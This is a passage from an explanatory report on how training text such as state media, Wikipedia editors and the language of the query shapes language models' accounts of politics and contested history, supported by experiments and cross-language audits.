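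The 80% figure also measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much. A model that became slightly more favourable on every question would score 100%. To address this, the team had GPT-4o rate each answer without comparing it to another. Scripted news again increased the share of favourable answers more than the other kinds of text did.

This is the strongest evidence that the text causes the change, because the team chose what to add. The size of the effect in a commercial model is less certain. Llama 2 13b is small by current standards, and the team trained only a limited set of added parameters to save computing time. They also added the state text at the end of pretraining, when text tends to influence a model more, whereas a commercial developer would normally mix it with the rest of the training text.

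The effect of the scripted news also depends on post-training. It shrank when the team translated the post-training examples into Chinese. The original post-training used about 6,700 examples, mostly in English, so a commercial developer with far more examples in many languages might weaken the effect further, or might leave it in place if nobody writing those examples is looking for it. The main result held when the team repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model. Some of the effect also appeared in answers to questions in other languages, especially those that share characters with Chinese.

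### Asking commercial models in Chinese and English

If commercial models have learned from state media in the same way, they should speak more favourably of China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, using questions about leaders, institutions and political systems. Software translated the answers so that each pair appeared in a single language, and nine research assistants chose the more favourable one without knowing which had originally been in Chinese. They chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time on average for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for other questions. The team published its plan for this test in advance, which limited its freedom to pick questions or analyses that gave the desired result.

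They then tested more models on a larger set of questions, using model judges to rate the answers. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China in 68.8% of pairs for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude Opus, and in 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for the more capable GPT-4o. Correcting the judges' ratings against a sample of human ratings made little difference. Two comparisons between models are too few to establish that the gap grows with size, but neither suggests that more capable models avoid it.

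This test shows that a model's answers differ between languages, but not why. Chinese speakers who have never read a government script may still write more warmly about China than English speakers do, and a model trained on their text would show the same gap. A developer may also have post-trained the model differently in the two languages. The model might even treat a question in Chinese as a sign that the user is in China and adjust its answer.

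The results for other countries are some evidence that ordinary patriotism isn't the whole explanation. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese, with shares between 53.5% and 77.8%, but showed no clear pattern for the United States or Britain. Patriotic Chinese writers have no obvious reason to praise North Korea's institutions, while state media has reason to treat friendly governments gently. But the public may have absorbed the same attitudes from the news, in which case the models would be learning them from both state media and the public.

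DeepSeek's R1 model gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's for 99% of the questions, and it did so in English as well as Chinese. Comparing R1's answers across languages might therefore miss much of its slant. Its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so the answers may reflect deliberate choices in post-training as well as framing inherited from its pretraining text.

To see whether ordinary users would see the same difference, the team took 822 prompts mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They added 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the commercial models they tested were again more favourable in Chinese.

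The team also examined a sample of 98 WildChat conversations about Chinese politics to see what users wanted. In almost half, users asked ChatGPT to produce something, such as a school essay or a work document, and in about 30% they asked for information or an opinion. A student who needs an essay for a Chinese school may want the official phrases, so a model that used them would be following the request. The same phrases would mislead someone who had asked for an independent assessment.

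### A comparison of 37 countries

In the last study, Waight and colleagues tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, so that the country's own media would probably supply much of the political text in that language. They asked four commercial models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in the national language and in English. They then compared the answers with the country's score on the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders.

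For countries with less press freedom, models' answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to the country than their answers in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were more critical.

Each country contributes only one language, and countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth, national politics and how much their people write online. Any of these differences could contribute to the pattern. The team could not assign press freedom at random, so this study shows a correlation, and the causal claim depends on the experiment with Llama.

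Some additional tests rule out simpler explanations. If models were just more polite in certain languages, they would also favour foreign countries more in those languages. The team asked about the United States and China in each language and generally did not find the same relationship with press freedom, although languages from countries with a less free press did show some extra favour towards China. To check whether the gap came from unusually harsh English text about some governments, the team replaced English with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language. The results were similar, except for Claude Sonnet when Chinese was the comparison. Five other measures of censorship and media freedom gave broadly the same pattern.

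### Do newer models still do it?

The *Nature* paper's main tests used models that were already old when it was published, so the team repeated several of the tests with models available around that time. *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website, describes a test of ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models completed more of the state phrases than the older ones had.

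Some of that increase may come from changes in the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment, and they could write up to 256 tokens instead of 64. The scoring also accepted a match anywhere in the answer instead of only at the start, so a longer answer had more chances to contain one. The team rescored the older models' answers in the same way but did not ask those models the questions again. Comparing the two kinds of phrase within each model is safer, since both went through the same procedure. In that comparison, the newer models still completed state phrases at least as often as general web phrases.

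*Cross-National Audit*, another of the project's pages, reports that models from 2026 again gave more favourable answers in the national language when a country's press was less free. Across the 37 countries and China, the correlation with press freedom was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. For most of these models, a panel of six model judges rated the answers, which reduces the chance that one judge's slant produced the result.

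This time the team left out questions that a model refused to answer in either language. GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the political questions, while DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%. DeepSeek may have refused the questions on which its answers would differ most between the two languages, so its score is hard to compare with the others. The difference between languages remained after two years of development. The team did not repeat the pretraining experiment with a commercial model, so the new results don't provide another test of what causes the difference.

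### From state media to volunteer editors

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to influence a model most when it produces a large volume of a particular kind of text, phrases its main ideas consistently (which makes them easy for a model to learn), and uses a language that is under-represented in training and largely confined to one country. This is a hypothesis drawn from the six studies, which did not vary each condition separately.

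Volunteer editors can meet some of these conditions. The table shows how the conditions apply to Chinese state media, to Croatian Wikipedia during the years when a nationalist group controlled it, and to a small Wikipedia edition written by volunteers in a language with little other text online.

| Condition | Chinese state media | Croatian Wikipedia under the group | Small volunteer edition |
|---|---|---|---|
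| Large volume | Yes, especially on politics | Not overall, but perhaps on particular events | A large share of a small total |
| Consistent phrasing | Yes, many newspapers print the same script | On some subjects, where administrators enforced the terms | Likely if a few people write most of it |
| Under-represented language, confined to one country | In part, since Chinese has a great deal of text | In part, since Serbian and Bosnian text is closely related | Usually |

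The small edition matches the hypothesis best in language but worst in volume. Few researchers would expect a few hundred articles to have the effect of 3 million documents. But the competing text is also scarce, and 6,400 examples were enough to change the answers of a model that knew little Chinese. That experiment can't show whether the same number of examples would matter if the developer mixed them into trillions of words in other languages.

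Newspapers working from a script and volunteer encyclopedia editors probably differ most in how much wording they repeat. Hundreds of newspapers may print the same script, and other sites then copy parts of it. An encyclopedia usually has one article on each event. Its editors can repeat a term such as "collection camp" across many articles, and other websites can copy those articles, but volunteers who share a view still tend to express it in different words. If a model learns repeated wording most easily, it should learn a volunteer community's standard names for events before it learns the community's arguments about them.

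States can also remove competing accounts. China's government promotes its own text and censors criticism, and both increase its share of the text that remains. The administrators of Croatian Wikipedia could delete a critic's sentence from the encyclopedia, but not from a newspaper or a university website. Volunteers come closest to having a state's control when their encyclopedia is almost the only source on an event in that language.

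This kind of influence can occur without political control. A smaller study by Waight and colleagues examined models' answers about childhood vaccination, using 41 different national schedules from more than 59 countries. The results suggested that public health authorities also influence what models say in their country's language, and that the effect depends on how far the language is confined to that country. A health authority is still an official body whose schedule many other sites repeat, so it is more like a ministry than a group of hobbyists.

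The questions and the scoring also limit the comparison. Most questions in the *Nature* paper asked for a judgement, such as whether a country is a democracy or whether someone was a good leader. Some were about historical leaders, including Mao Zedong, Stalin and Churchill, but each answer received a single rating for how favourable it was. If an account of a war praised nobody and left out a massacre, that rating would not detect the omission. Researchers who audit models on contested history ask more specific questions.

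Researchers could test the influence of volunteer editors directly by combining the design of the Llama experiment with an encyclopedia's edit history. They could train one copy of a model on the Croatian edition as it stood in 2019 and another on the edition after editors had rewritten it, keeping all other Croatian text the same. They could then ask each copy what Jasenovac was and how many people died there. Any consistent difference in the answers would come from the editors' changes.

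## When a language has little text, does the model follow that text or English?

A narrow community can write most of the text in a language and still contribute almost nothing to a model's training data. Croatian makes up only about 0.1% of the documents in FineWeb2, even though that collection excludes English. When asked in such a language about national history, a model may repeat the local account, because it has seen little else in that language, or it may take its account from English text and express it in the local language.

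When asked about Ostrel, the invented town, a model would use the word "liberation" if it followed the local account and the local equivalent of "sack" if it followed the English one. Which account it follows depends largely on how much it carries over from one language to another.

### Shared words and shared facts

Early measurements used simple factual questions, such as where Steve Jobs worked. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, had several models rank about ten possible answers to each question and compared the rankings between languages. Their score measures agreement whether or not the answers are right, and about 63% of its weight falls on the first choice. Average agreement was low in every model, and only 25% in BLOOM-3b, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Larger versions of BLOOM answered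 more questions correctly but were hardly more consistent across languages.

The best predictor of agreement was shared vocabulary, the number of tokens two languages have in common. Across 53 languages, its correlation with agreement was between 0.61 and 0.65, depending on the model. Agreement correlated less with how closely the languages are related, at 0.28 to 0.40.

Qi and colleagues also altered BLOOM-3b's parameters so that, in English, it favoured the false statement that Steve Jobs worked for Microsoft. When they compared the model's scores for Apple and Microsoft in other languages, Microsoft got 88% of the combined score in Spanish and 76% in Vietnamese, but only 19% in Hungarian and 9% in Greek. All six facts they altered followed this pattern, but six is a small sample. BLOOM's developers also had not chosen Hungarian or Greek as training languages, so the model's weakness in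 both may explain part of the difference.

### What an English sentence is worth

A more recent experiment comes close to measuring *w*, the weight of an English sentence relative to a local one in the earlier calculation about Ostrel. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, trained models from scratch on half English and half Arabic or Russian text. They added documents about 2,048 invented facts, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and showed each fact 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language. Multiple-choice questions then revealed how much each exposure had helped:

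value of a foreign exposure = (accuracy gained per exposure in the other language) ÷ (accuracy gained per exposure in the language of the question)

A value of 100% would mean that reading a fact in English helps a model answer in Arabic as much as reading it in Arabic does. In models with 360 million parameters, the value was 0.9% for English and Arabic and 1.9% for English and Russian. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it was 5.9%.

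The table shows the results of the Ostrel calculation with these values, where 80 of 100 local sentences use "liberation" and every English sentence uses "sack". The last row comes from an artificial pair of languages described below.

| Experiment | *w* | Share of "liberation" with 1,000 English sentences | English sentences needed for "sack" to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic, small model | 0.009 | 73% | About 8,900 |
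| English and Russian, small model | 0.019 | 67% | About 4,200 |
| Larger model | 0.059 | 50% | About 1,400 |
| Two copies of English with half-shared tokens | 0.827 | 9% | About 100 |

On these figures, a model would give the local account of an obscure siege but the English account of a battle that English writers mention tens of thousands of times. The calculation is rough, because the invented facts had one right answer and no rival version, and a model might carry a historical judgement between languages more or less easily than a product description.

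To find out what blocks the transfer, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English with the same grammar and words but separate sets of tokens. Hardly any knowledge passed between the copies. The team then made each pair of matching tokens share part of its embedding, the list of numbers that represents a token in the model. Sharing 20% of the embedding raised the value of a foreign exposure to 8.6%, and sharing 50% raised it to 82.7%. Different tokens can therefore block transfer even without any difference in culture or grammar, and a language with its own script shares few tokens with English.

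In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why models separate languages. They trained very small models on thousands of invented births and deaths, described in two artificial languages. All the models recalled facts almost perfectly in the language in which those facts had appeared, but accuracy in the other language ranged from 40% to 100%. Models kept the languages apart when the language was easy to recognise and when it helped to predict the content, for example because one language mentioned certain cities more often. Transfer between the languages improved when the team added events that made each city and year equally common in both, and got worse when they added the same number of events in a way that increased the imbalance.

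Language predicts content unusually well when history is contested. If local sentences about Ostrel nearly always use "liberation" and English ones nearly always use "sack", a model can reduce its prediction errors by treating the two languages separately. By this reasoning, models should share disputed names between languages less readily than birth dates. However, Blum and colleagues did not test disputed events, and their models had only about 2 million parameters.

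### Larger models carry over more, but unevenly

Commercial models do better than these experiments might suggest. For *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote 384 questions, such as who usually dubs Brad Pitt's characters in German, from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions. When Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model from early 2025, answered a question correctly in the article's language, it also answered correctly in the other languages 65% of the time. GPT-4o did so 67% of the time.

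The gap between 65% and 0.9% has several likely causes. The commercial models are far larger. The two numbers also measure different things, because a fact a model has seen many times may become available in another language even if each exposure adds very little. Goldman and colleagues also had to assume that a subject with no article in an edition is rare in that language's web text generally, which they could not check for models with secret training data.

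Transfer varied greatly between pairs of languages. It was 100% from German to Indonesian, which both use the Latin script, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. It also depended on direction. Facts from Hindi articles reached other languages 78.6% of the time on average, while facts from other languages reached Hindi only 59.6% of the time. A small edition's content may therefore appear in answers to people who have never read its language, while speakers of that language may get fewer facts from other editions. In the experiment with Chinese state news, the effect similarly spread to languages that share characters with Chinese.

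In the Qwen 2.5 family of open models, transfer between languages rose quickly with size up to 14 billion parameters, but a model five times larger gained only about 7 points more. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, a 2025 paper, suggests that large models may have enough capacity to handle each language partly separately, which would limit sharing between languages.

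Models also carry over little of what they learn in English to low-resource languages. After researchers taught GPT-4o-mini some fictional facts in English, it answered 97% of questions about them correctly in English but only 19% in Zulu, according to *Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025).

A model can give the same answers in two languages even if it transfers little between them. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters on real and invented people. When a model correctly answered a question about a real person in English, it also answered correctly in other languages about nine times in ten. For the invented people, who appeared only in English facts the team had added, the best rate was 47%, in French, and no model exceeded 27% in Chinese. The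 rates probably differ because the models' training text covered the real people in several languages. If a model's accounts of a war agree in English and Croatian, it may likewise have learned each from separate text.

### English inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer revises the numbers that represent the text so far. A method called the logit lens shows which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with 2,862 facts in six languages. When the final answer was right, the correct English word usually became the top candidate first, and the word in the question's language replaced it only in the last layers.

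In 22% of wrong answers, the right English word had appeared in the middle layers, but the model failed to convert it. In the other 78%, the right answer appeared in neither language. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) calls the logit lens alone "suggestive rather than causal evidence". But when Lu and colleagues changed the model's internal numbers to strengthen both English recall and the conversion that follows it, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points. The English stage therefore appears to contribute to the answer in this model.

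Languages may come to share a model's middle layers even without English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on mixtures with between 20% and 90% English, and one on French, German, Arabic and Chinese alone. They broke the models' activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to particular words or ideas, and measured how evenly each feature was active across languages. Features in the early and late layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were mostly shared, even in the model trained without English. Training on several languages may normally produce shared middle layers, which a large amount of English may then pull towards English words.

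These findings don't show whose history a model repeats. A model could learn from Croatian pages that an army liberated a town, then represent the event in its middle layers with the English word "liberation". The claim would still come from Croatian text. A model might also take the date and causes of an event from English text, while its late layers supply the customary local name. These experiments used facts with a single right answer, so they can't show how often either case occurs.

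### English and Western defaults

There is stronger evidence that models lean towards English when they write. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, found that text generated by open models is heavily biased towards English, even when the models were designed to be multilingual. Llama 2's pretraining text was about 90% English. Research summarised in *I play of the cello* (2026) found that models also overuse English-like vocabulary and grammar when they write in other languages. Developers reinforce the pattern when they translate English training sets to make multilingual ones, a practice that *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) describes as common.

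English also affects how models work through a task. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes tests of agents (models that use software tools) on tasks in several languages. The agents translated the tasks into English, planned in English and then answered. Telling them to reason in the language of the task worked less than 1% of the time. When the experimenters removed the translation tool, the agents' answers agreed less across languages, especially for the models that had used the tool most.

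This habit could favour the English account even if little knowledge passes between languages in pretraining. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A model that translates a question about Ostrel into English while reasoning no longer has the local name to work from, and it will draw on English text about the event. Its final answer may then be a translation of what it recalled in English. Comparing models' answers with and without this reasoning could measure the effect.

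Some evidence points to a Western default in what models know. Earlier studies cited by Oji and colleagues found that multilingual models favour Western people and things and store culturally specific knowledge less reliably. Another study, cited by Qi and colleagues, tested everyday knowledge about different countries and found that models often answered questions about a country best in a language other than that country's own.

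A model that prefers English words may not prefer Anglophone views of history. English text contains more than one account of most wars, and some of it comes from the communities involved. Emigrants write in English, local historians publish translations, and editors from a small country often write the English Wikipedia articles on its battles. Even a model that relied entirely on English might therefore repeat the small community's version of an obscure event.

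### Three kinds of language

The two predictions fare differently depending on how much text a language has and how many tokens it shares with others.

| Kind of language | If local text prevails | If English prevails | Better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, with its own script, such as Georgian | The answer uses names and causes from a few local authors | The answer matches the English one and leaves out what English omits | Local text for obscure events, English for famous ones |
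| Small, close to larger ones, such as Croatian | The answer draws on Croatian text and on neighbours' text | As above | A mixture that varies by event |
| Large, such as Chinese or Russian | The answer follows a national mainstream or the state | As above | Local text, though seldom from a narrow community |

For a language with its own script, the closest evidence comes from Persian. Oji and colleagues tested a model on facts about globally famous subjects and subjects rooted in the Persian-speaking world. Both groups were about equally common in the Persian text, but in the English text the median Persian subject had 284 mentions, compared with 196,000 for the median famous one. The team then deleted all Persian sentences about these subjects. Of the facts it knew in English, the resulting model got 41.5% right in Persian for famous subjects and 25.0% for Persian ones, the latter no better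 than a model never trained on Persian.

Most of a small nation's history resembles the Persian subjects. Little is written in English about its minor sieges and local heroes, so a model has little English knowledge to transfer and must rely on local text or guess. But Persian is a fairly large language, and its typical test subject was mentioned about 40,000 times in the Persian text. In a smaller language, a subject may be mentioned too rarely for a model to learn any account of it, and the model may then invent one.

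Thousands of short, near-identical articles in a small Wikipedia edition could conceivably lower a model's accuracy in that language. When Oji and colleagues replaced the deleted sentences with neutral ones that named the subject but contained no facts about it, accuracy in Persian fell from 32.4% to 28.0%. They suggest that repeated empty mentions may weaken what the model learned from English.

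Croatian is different because it shares most of its vocabulary with Bosnian and with Serbian written in Latin letters, so text in those languages should count for much more than English text. Suppose 80 of 100 Croatian sentences about an event use a nationalist group's term, while 200 Serbian and Bosnian sentences use another. If each Serbian or Bosnian sentence counted for 0.02 of a Croatian one, the group's term would make up 77% of the weighted total. With a weight of 0.8, near the value for the half-shared copies of English, it would make up 31%.

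No study described here has measured this weight for Croatian, and models don't always carry facts over between related languages. BLOOM-3b placed David Cameron's workplace in London when Qi and colleagues asked in Russian, but in Moscow when they asked in Ukrainian. The two questions had few tokens in common, although the languages share many. BLOOM's developers had not chosen either language for training, so this is an extreme case. Serbian written in Cyrillic could have a similar mismatch with Croatian. If the weight is high, Croatian text also influences answers in related languages, so the captured Croatian articles could have affected answers in Bosnian.

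When a language has a lot of text, a model can learn a full account of most national events from local sources, and that account would remain largely intact if the model gave English text little weight. This is consistent with commercial models giving more favourable answers about China in Chinese.

### Web search as a second route

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a narrow source can reach the user even if it was never in the training text. *Bridging Language Gaps* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) explains that such a system quickly selects documents, reranks the best ones more carefully, and passes them to a language model that writes the answer. The system can favor certain languages at each stage.

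The first selection of documents tends to favour English. *Enhancing Multilingual RAG Systems with Debiased Language Preference-Guided Query Fusion* (2026) reports tests in which English documents often got higher preference scores than documents in the question's language. Rerankers favour both English and the question's language. With one widely used reranker, about 60% of the candidate documents were in one of the two, according to *All Languages Matter* (2026). The model that writes the answer can add another language preference. *Linguistic Nepotism* (2025) reports that models answering English questions often cited irrelevant English documents over relevant ones in other languages.

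A question in a small language is therefore likely to bring up English pages and a few local ones. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer from such a mix. They gave eight models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali, and asked the same question in both languages. They used only facts more recent than each model's training data, so the answers had to come from the articles.

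When the English article lacked the fact, commercial models found it in the other article whichever language the question was in. The three small open models did so less reliably, with gaps of 12 to 18 percentage points between question languages. The question's language mattered more when the team altered the English article to contradict the other one. On average, models then gave the non-English article's answer 56 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language.

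The preference persisted when the test was reversed, with the true fact in the English article and the false one in the other article, so it was not just a bias against the altered article. In this version, GPT-5.5 gave the true answer to 76.5% of the English questions but only 20.4% of the questions in the other languages. In the main test, the effect for the open models, whose probabilities the team could measure, was generally strongest in languages with less text, such as Bengali, and weakest in French.

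The contradictions were simple changes to dates, numbers, names and places, so the two articles each model was given plainly conflicted. Differences in framing are harder to spot, because two accounts can disagree about what a battle meant without contradicting each other on any fact. A model might blend them, or follow the local article without any sign of a conflict.

A preference for the user's language is often reasonable. People generally prefer search results they can read, and models answer non-English questions less accurately when the supporting passage is in English, as *MLAIRE* (2026) points out. But when a few like-minded editors wrote the only page on an event in that language, the same preference gives their page great influence. In 2018, a chatbot that searched in Croatian for Jasenovac could have found the article that called it a "collection and labour camp" and repeated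 that description, regardless of its training text. Today the same search would find the rewritten article, which might correct what the model had learned from old copies.

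## Do models tell contested history differently in different languages?

Models do tell contested history differently in different languages, but how much depends on the subject. Their accounts of famous people and well-documented crimes are much the same in every language, while their accounts of less famous people, smaller events and disputed judgements vary more. The evidence comes from audits, in which researchers ask finished models the same questions in several languages and compare the answers. An audit shows what users of each language would read, but rarely why the answers differ.

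### Who invented the radio?

Russia celebrates Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, and Italy celebrates Guglielmo Marconi. For *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21 such disputes and wrote questions about them in 12 languages. In June 2026 they asked 11 models, including GPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, each question five times. A model judge listed the claimants named in each of the 75,896 answers. A second model judge, from another developer, matched 98.4% of the decisions that both made, but no human checked a sample.

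Each claimant's associated language is the main language of the country that claims the invention. The table shows how often answers named some of the claimants.

| Claimant | Invention or discovery | Associated language | Named when asked in that language | Named when asked in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popov | Radio | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng | Printing with movable type | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
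| Santos-Dumont | Aeroplane | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Choe Yun-ui | Printing with movable type | Korean | 71% | 59% |
| Meucci | Telephone | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Paulescu | Insulin | Romanian | 68% | 69% |
| Wright brothers | Aeroplane | English | 99% | 98% |
| Bell | Telephone | English | 100% | 100% |

Popov's gain of 37 percentage points is almost twice the next largest, and the average across all claimants was 6.3 points. Asking in the associated language raised the odds of a mention by 80%, after adjustment for factors such as answer length. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the percentage itself rises by much less. An 80% increase in the odds wouldraise a 50% chance of being named to 64%, and a 98% chance to 98.9%.

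This is also why the language of the question barely changes how often models name famous English-speaking inventors. Models name Bell and the Wright brothers in nearly every answer in any language, so the rate can hardly rise. Someone who asks in Russian will usually read about both the famous claimant and the rival, while someone who asks in English may read only about the famous claimant.

Only 4.6% of answers presented one claimant as the undisputed inventor and left out all the rivals. An ordinary user would see this more often, because more than four-fifths of the questions named two claimants and asked the model to choose between them. When the question named nobody, 11.2% of answers left out all the rivals, and asking in the language associated with a claimant tripled the odds that the answer mentioned them. Omission was most common for insulin, at 23.6%, where the Canadian Frederick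 Banting is much better known than the Romanian Nicolae Paulescu.

The audit counted mentions, so an answer that named Popov only to dismiss his claim counted the same as one that credited him with the invention.

As a control, the team included magnetic resonance imaging, a method of scanning the body. The three main claimants to its invention are all associated with English, so speakers of other languages have no national rival to promote. Answers in English still named the three 2 to 4 points more often than answers in other languages did. That gap is much smaller than Popov's 37 points but not far below Meucci's 6, so a gain of a few points is weak evidence that a model has learned a national account.

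The audit did not find the largest gains in languages with less text, even though a few authors have more influence there. None of the four claimants associated with Romanian, Swedish or Danish clearly gained. Three of them already appeared in at least 87% of answers in other languages, which left them little room. Paulescu, the fourth, had plenty of room but did not gain either. One claimant is not enough to draw a conclusion, but his result would make sense if models rely on English accounts when they answer in Romanian.

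Guey and colleagues also looked for what might explain the gains. They checked each claimant for eight kinds of official commemoration, such as a stamp, a museum display or a national holiday, and found that claimants with more of them gained more. Popov had all eight, after a Soviet campaign that established him as the inventor of radio and gave the country an annual Radio Day. But Choe Yun-ui and the Swiss clockmaker Jost Bürgi had none and gained 11 and 9 points.

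The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in the language of the question explained very little of the language effect. Adjusting for it reduced the effect only from 59% higher odds to 50% higher odds. The wording of the article could still matter, since a short article can call Popov the inventor of radio as plainly as a long one.

### Romanian history and unstable answers

A model's answers may differ between languages just because they also vary within a single language. Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) provide a way to check this in *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*. They gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, English and Russian, and asked each model to answer yes or no, then rate its agreement from 1 to 10, then write a short essay.

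The team ran the yes-or-no questions four times under identical conditions. Models gave the same answer all four times in 75% of cases in English and Hungarian, 78% in Romanian and 81% in Russian. If every question were equally unstable, 78% would mean that each answer had about a 6% chance of differing from the model's usual one, since 0.94⁴ is about 0.78. Two runs in the same language would then disagree about 11% of the time. If the instability came instead from a few questions that the model answered yes or no at random, two runs would disagree about 13% of the time. A comparison of single answers in two languages would find at least that much disagreement even if language had no effect.

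Some of the differences between languages were much larger than this. The team scored how well the answers in each language matched the majority view across all models and languages. Russian scored only 0.15 on the statement that Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's last communist leader, made "irrefutable" early contributions to the population's welfare. It scored 0.31 on the statement that the population, language and culture of Roman Dacia survived after the Romans withdrew. Hungarian scored 0.38 on whether Transylvania was predominantly Romanian in 1918. With 13 models, these scores would correspond to two, four and five models matching the majority view. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce gaps that wide, although these are the most extreme of 56 statement-language combinations.

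On other statements, the answers in different languages agreed almost completely. One was that the regime of Ion Antonescu, Romania's wartime dictator, was responsible for the crimes of the Holocaust in Romania. Another was that the Romanian lands had belonged to the Ottoman Empire to varying degrees and for varying periods.

The yes-or-no format exaggerates the disagreement on the rest. Several statements call for a value judgement, such as whether the 1920 peace treaty was an injustice to Hungarians or whether the cruelty of Vlad Țepeș, the medieval prince behind the Dracula legend, was pathological. A careful historian would not answer either question in one word, but the instructions forbade "It depends". If a model answers yes 55% of the time in one language and 45% in another, its most common answer flips even though the difference is small. The models' ratings often conflicted with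 their own yes-or-no answers, which suggests that many of those answers did not reflect a settled position. Translation could also affect the answers, since a slightly weaker word for "irrefutable" would make the Ceaușescu statement easier to accept.

Models also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes. In *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models*, an audit of tensions between the United States and China, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) corrected for this by asking about each statement and its reverse. If a model agrees both that China is in the right and that the United States is, the two answers cancel out, so only a consistent preference affects the result. Two of their models were equally inclined to agree, but after this correction one was neutral and the other biased. The Romanian statements had no reversed versions, so a model that agrees more readily in Russian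 than in Hungarian would appear to hold different views of history in the two languages.

### Whose territory is it?

Questions about disputed territory have few possible answers, so the answers are easier to compare across languages. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, built BorderLines, a set of 726 multiple-choice questions in 49 languages covering 251 territories from English Wikipedia's list of territorial disputes. They asked models which claimant each territory belonged to, once in English and once in the main language of each claimant.

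The consistency measure is the share of pairs of answers that agree. For example, Ceuta is a Spanish city on the North African coast that Morocco also claims. If a model says Ceuta belongs to Spain when asked in Spanish and English, but to Morocco when asked in Arabic, only one of the three pairs of answers agrees, so consistency is 33%.

A second measure uses the country that Wikipedia lists as controlling the territory, which is available for 161 of the 251:

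language gap = (share naming that country when asked in its language − share naming it when asked in a rival's language) ÷ share naming it when asked in a rival's language

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 named the controlling country in 76.9% of answers in that country's language and 63.2% of answers in rivals' languages. Dividing the 13.7-point difference by 63.2 gives a gap of about 22%. A gap of zero would mean that the language of the question makes no difference. GPT-4's consistency across all territories was 70.8%.

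A model can have a small gap and still do poorly in both languages. One version of mT5, an open model from Google, had a gap of only 2%, but it named the controlling country about half the time in each language, which is little better than guessing.

Li and colleagues then changed GPT-4's instructions to see whether they could narrow or widen the gap.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Language gap | Consistency, all territories | Consistency, territories with no single listed controller |
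|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the most likely owner | 21.6% | 70.8% | 65.6% |
| Answer as a UN peacekeeper | 10.2% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 33.8% | 63.7% | 52.8% |
| Consider each side's language and religion | 21.5% | 76.3% | 70.5% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the gap, but it also required the model to follow each territory's internationally recognised status. That changes the question from who owns the territory to whom other states recognise as its owner. On Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, the model answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian under the first instruction, and "Ukraine" in both languages under the peacekeeper instruction. For territories where the list gave no single controller, the peacekeeper instruction made the answers less consistent.

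GPT-4's short answer about Crimea in Russian named a country and added that the international community does not recognise the annexation. A reader would therefore have learned of the dispute, but the scoring counted only the country named.

BorderLines is now mainly of historical interest, because the newest models tested on it date from early 2024 and there seems to be no published run on current ones. Its reference answers also change when editors revise the Wikipedia list they come from. Of the 181 territories in both the 2021 and 2023 versions of the list, 21 had a different entry for the controller, because editors had replaced "unknown" with a country or a country with "unknown".

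### How many people died?

Differences in numbers are harder to dismiss as a matter of wording. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish ones. They gave the date and place of each strike and repeated each question 50 times in the attacker's language and in the language of the people attacked.

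The death tolls the model gave were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. These averages leave out evasive answers, in which the model denied that the attack had happened or described another event. Many Turkish answers, for instance, described Kurdish militants killing 13 Turkish captives in a cave. Evasive answers were much more common in the attacker's language, and counting them as zero deaths raises the difference to more than 50%.

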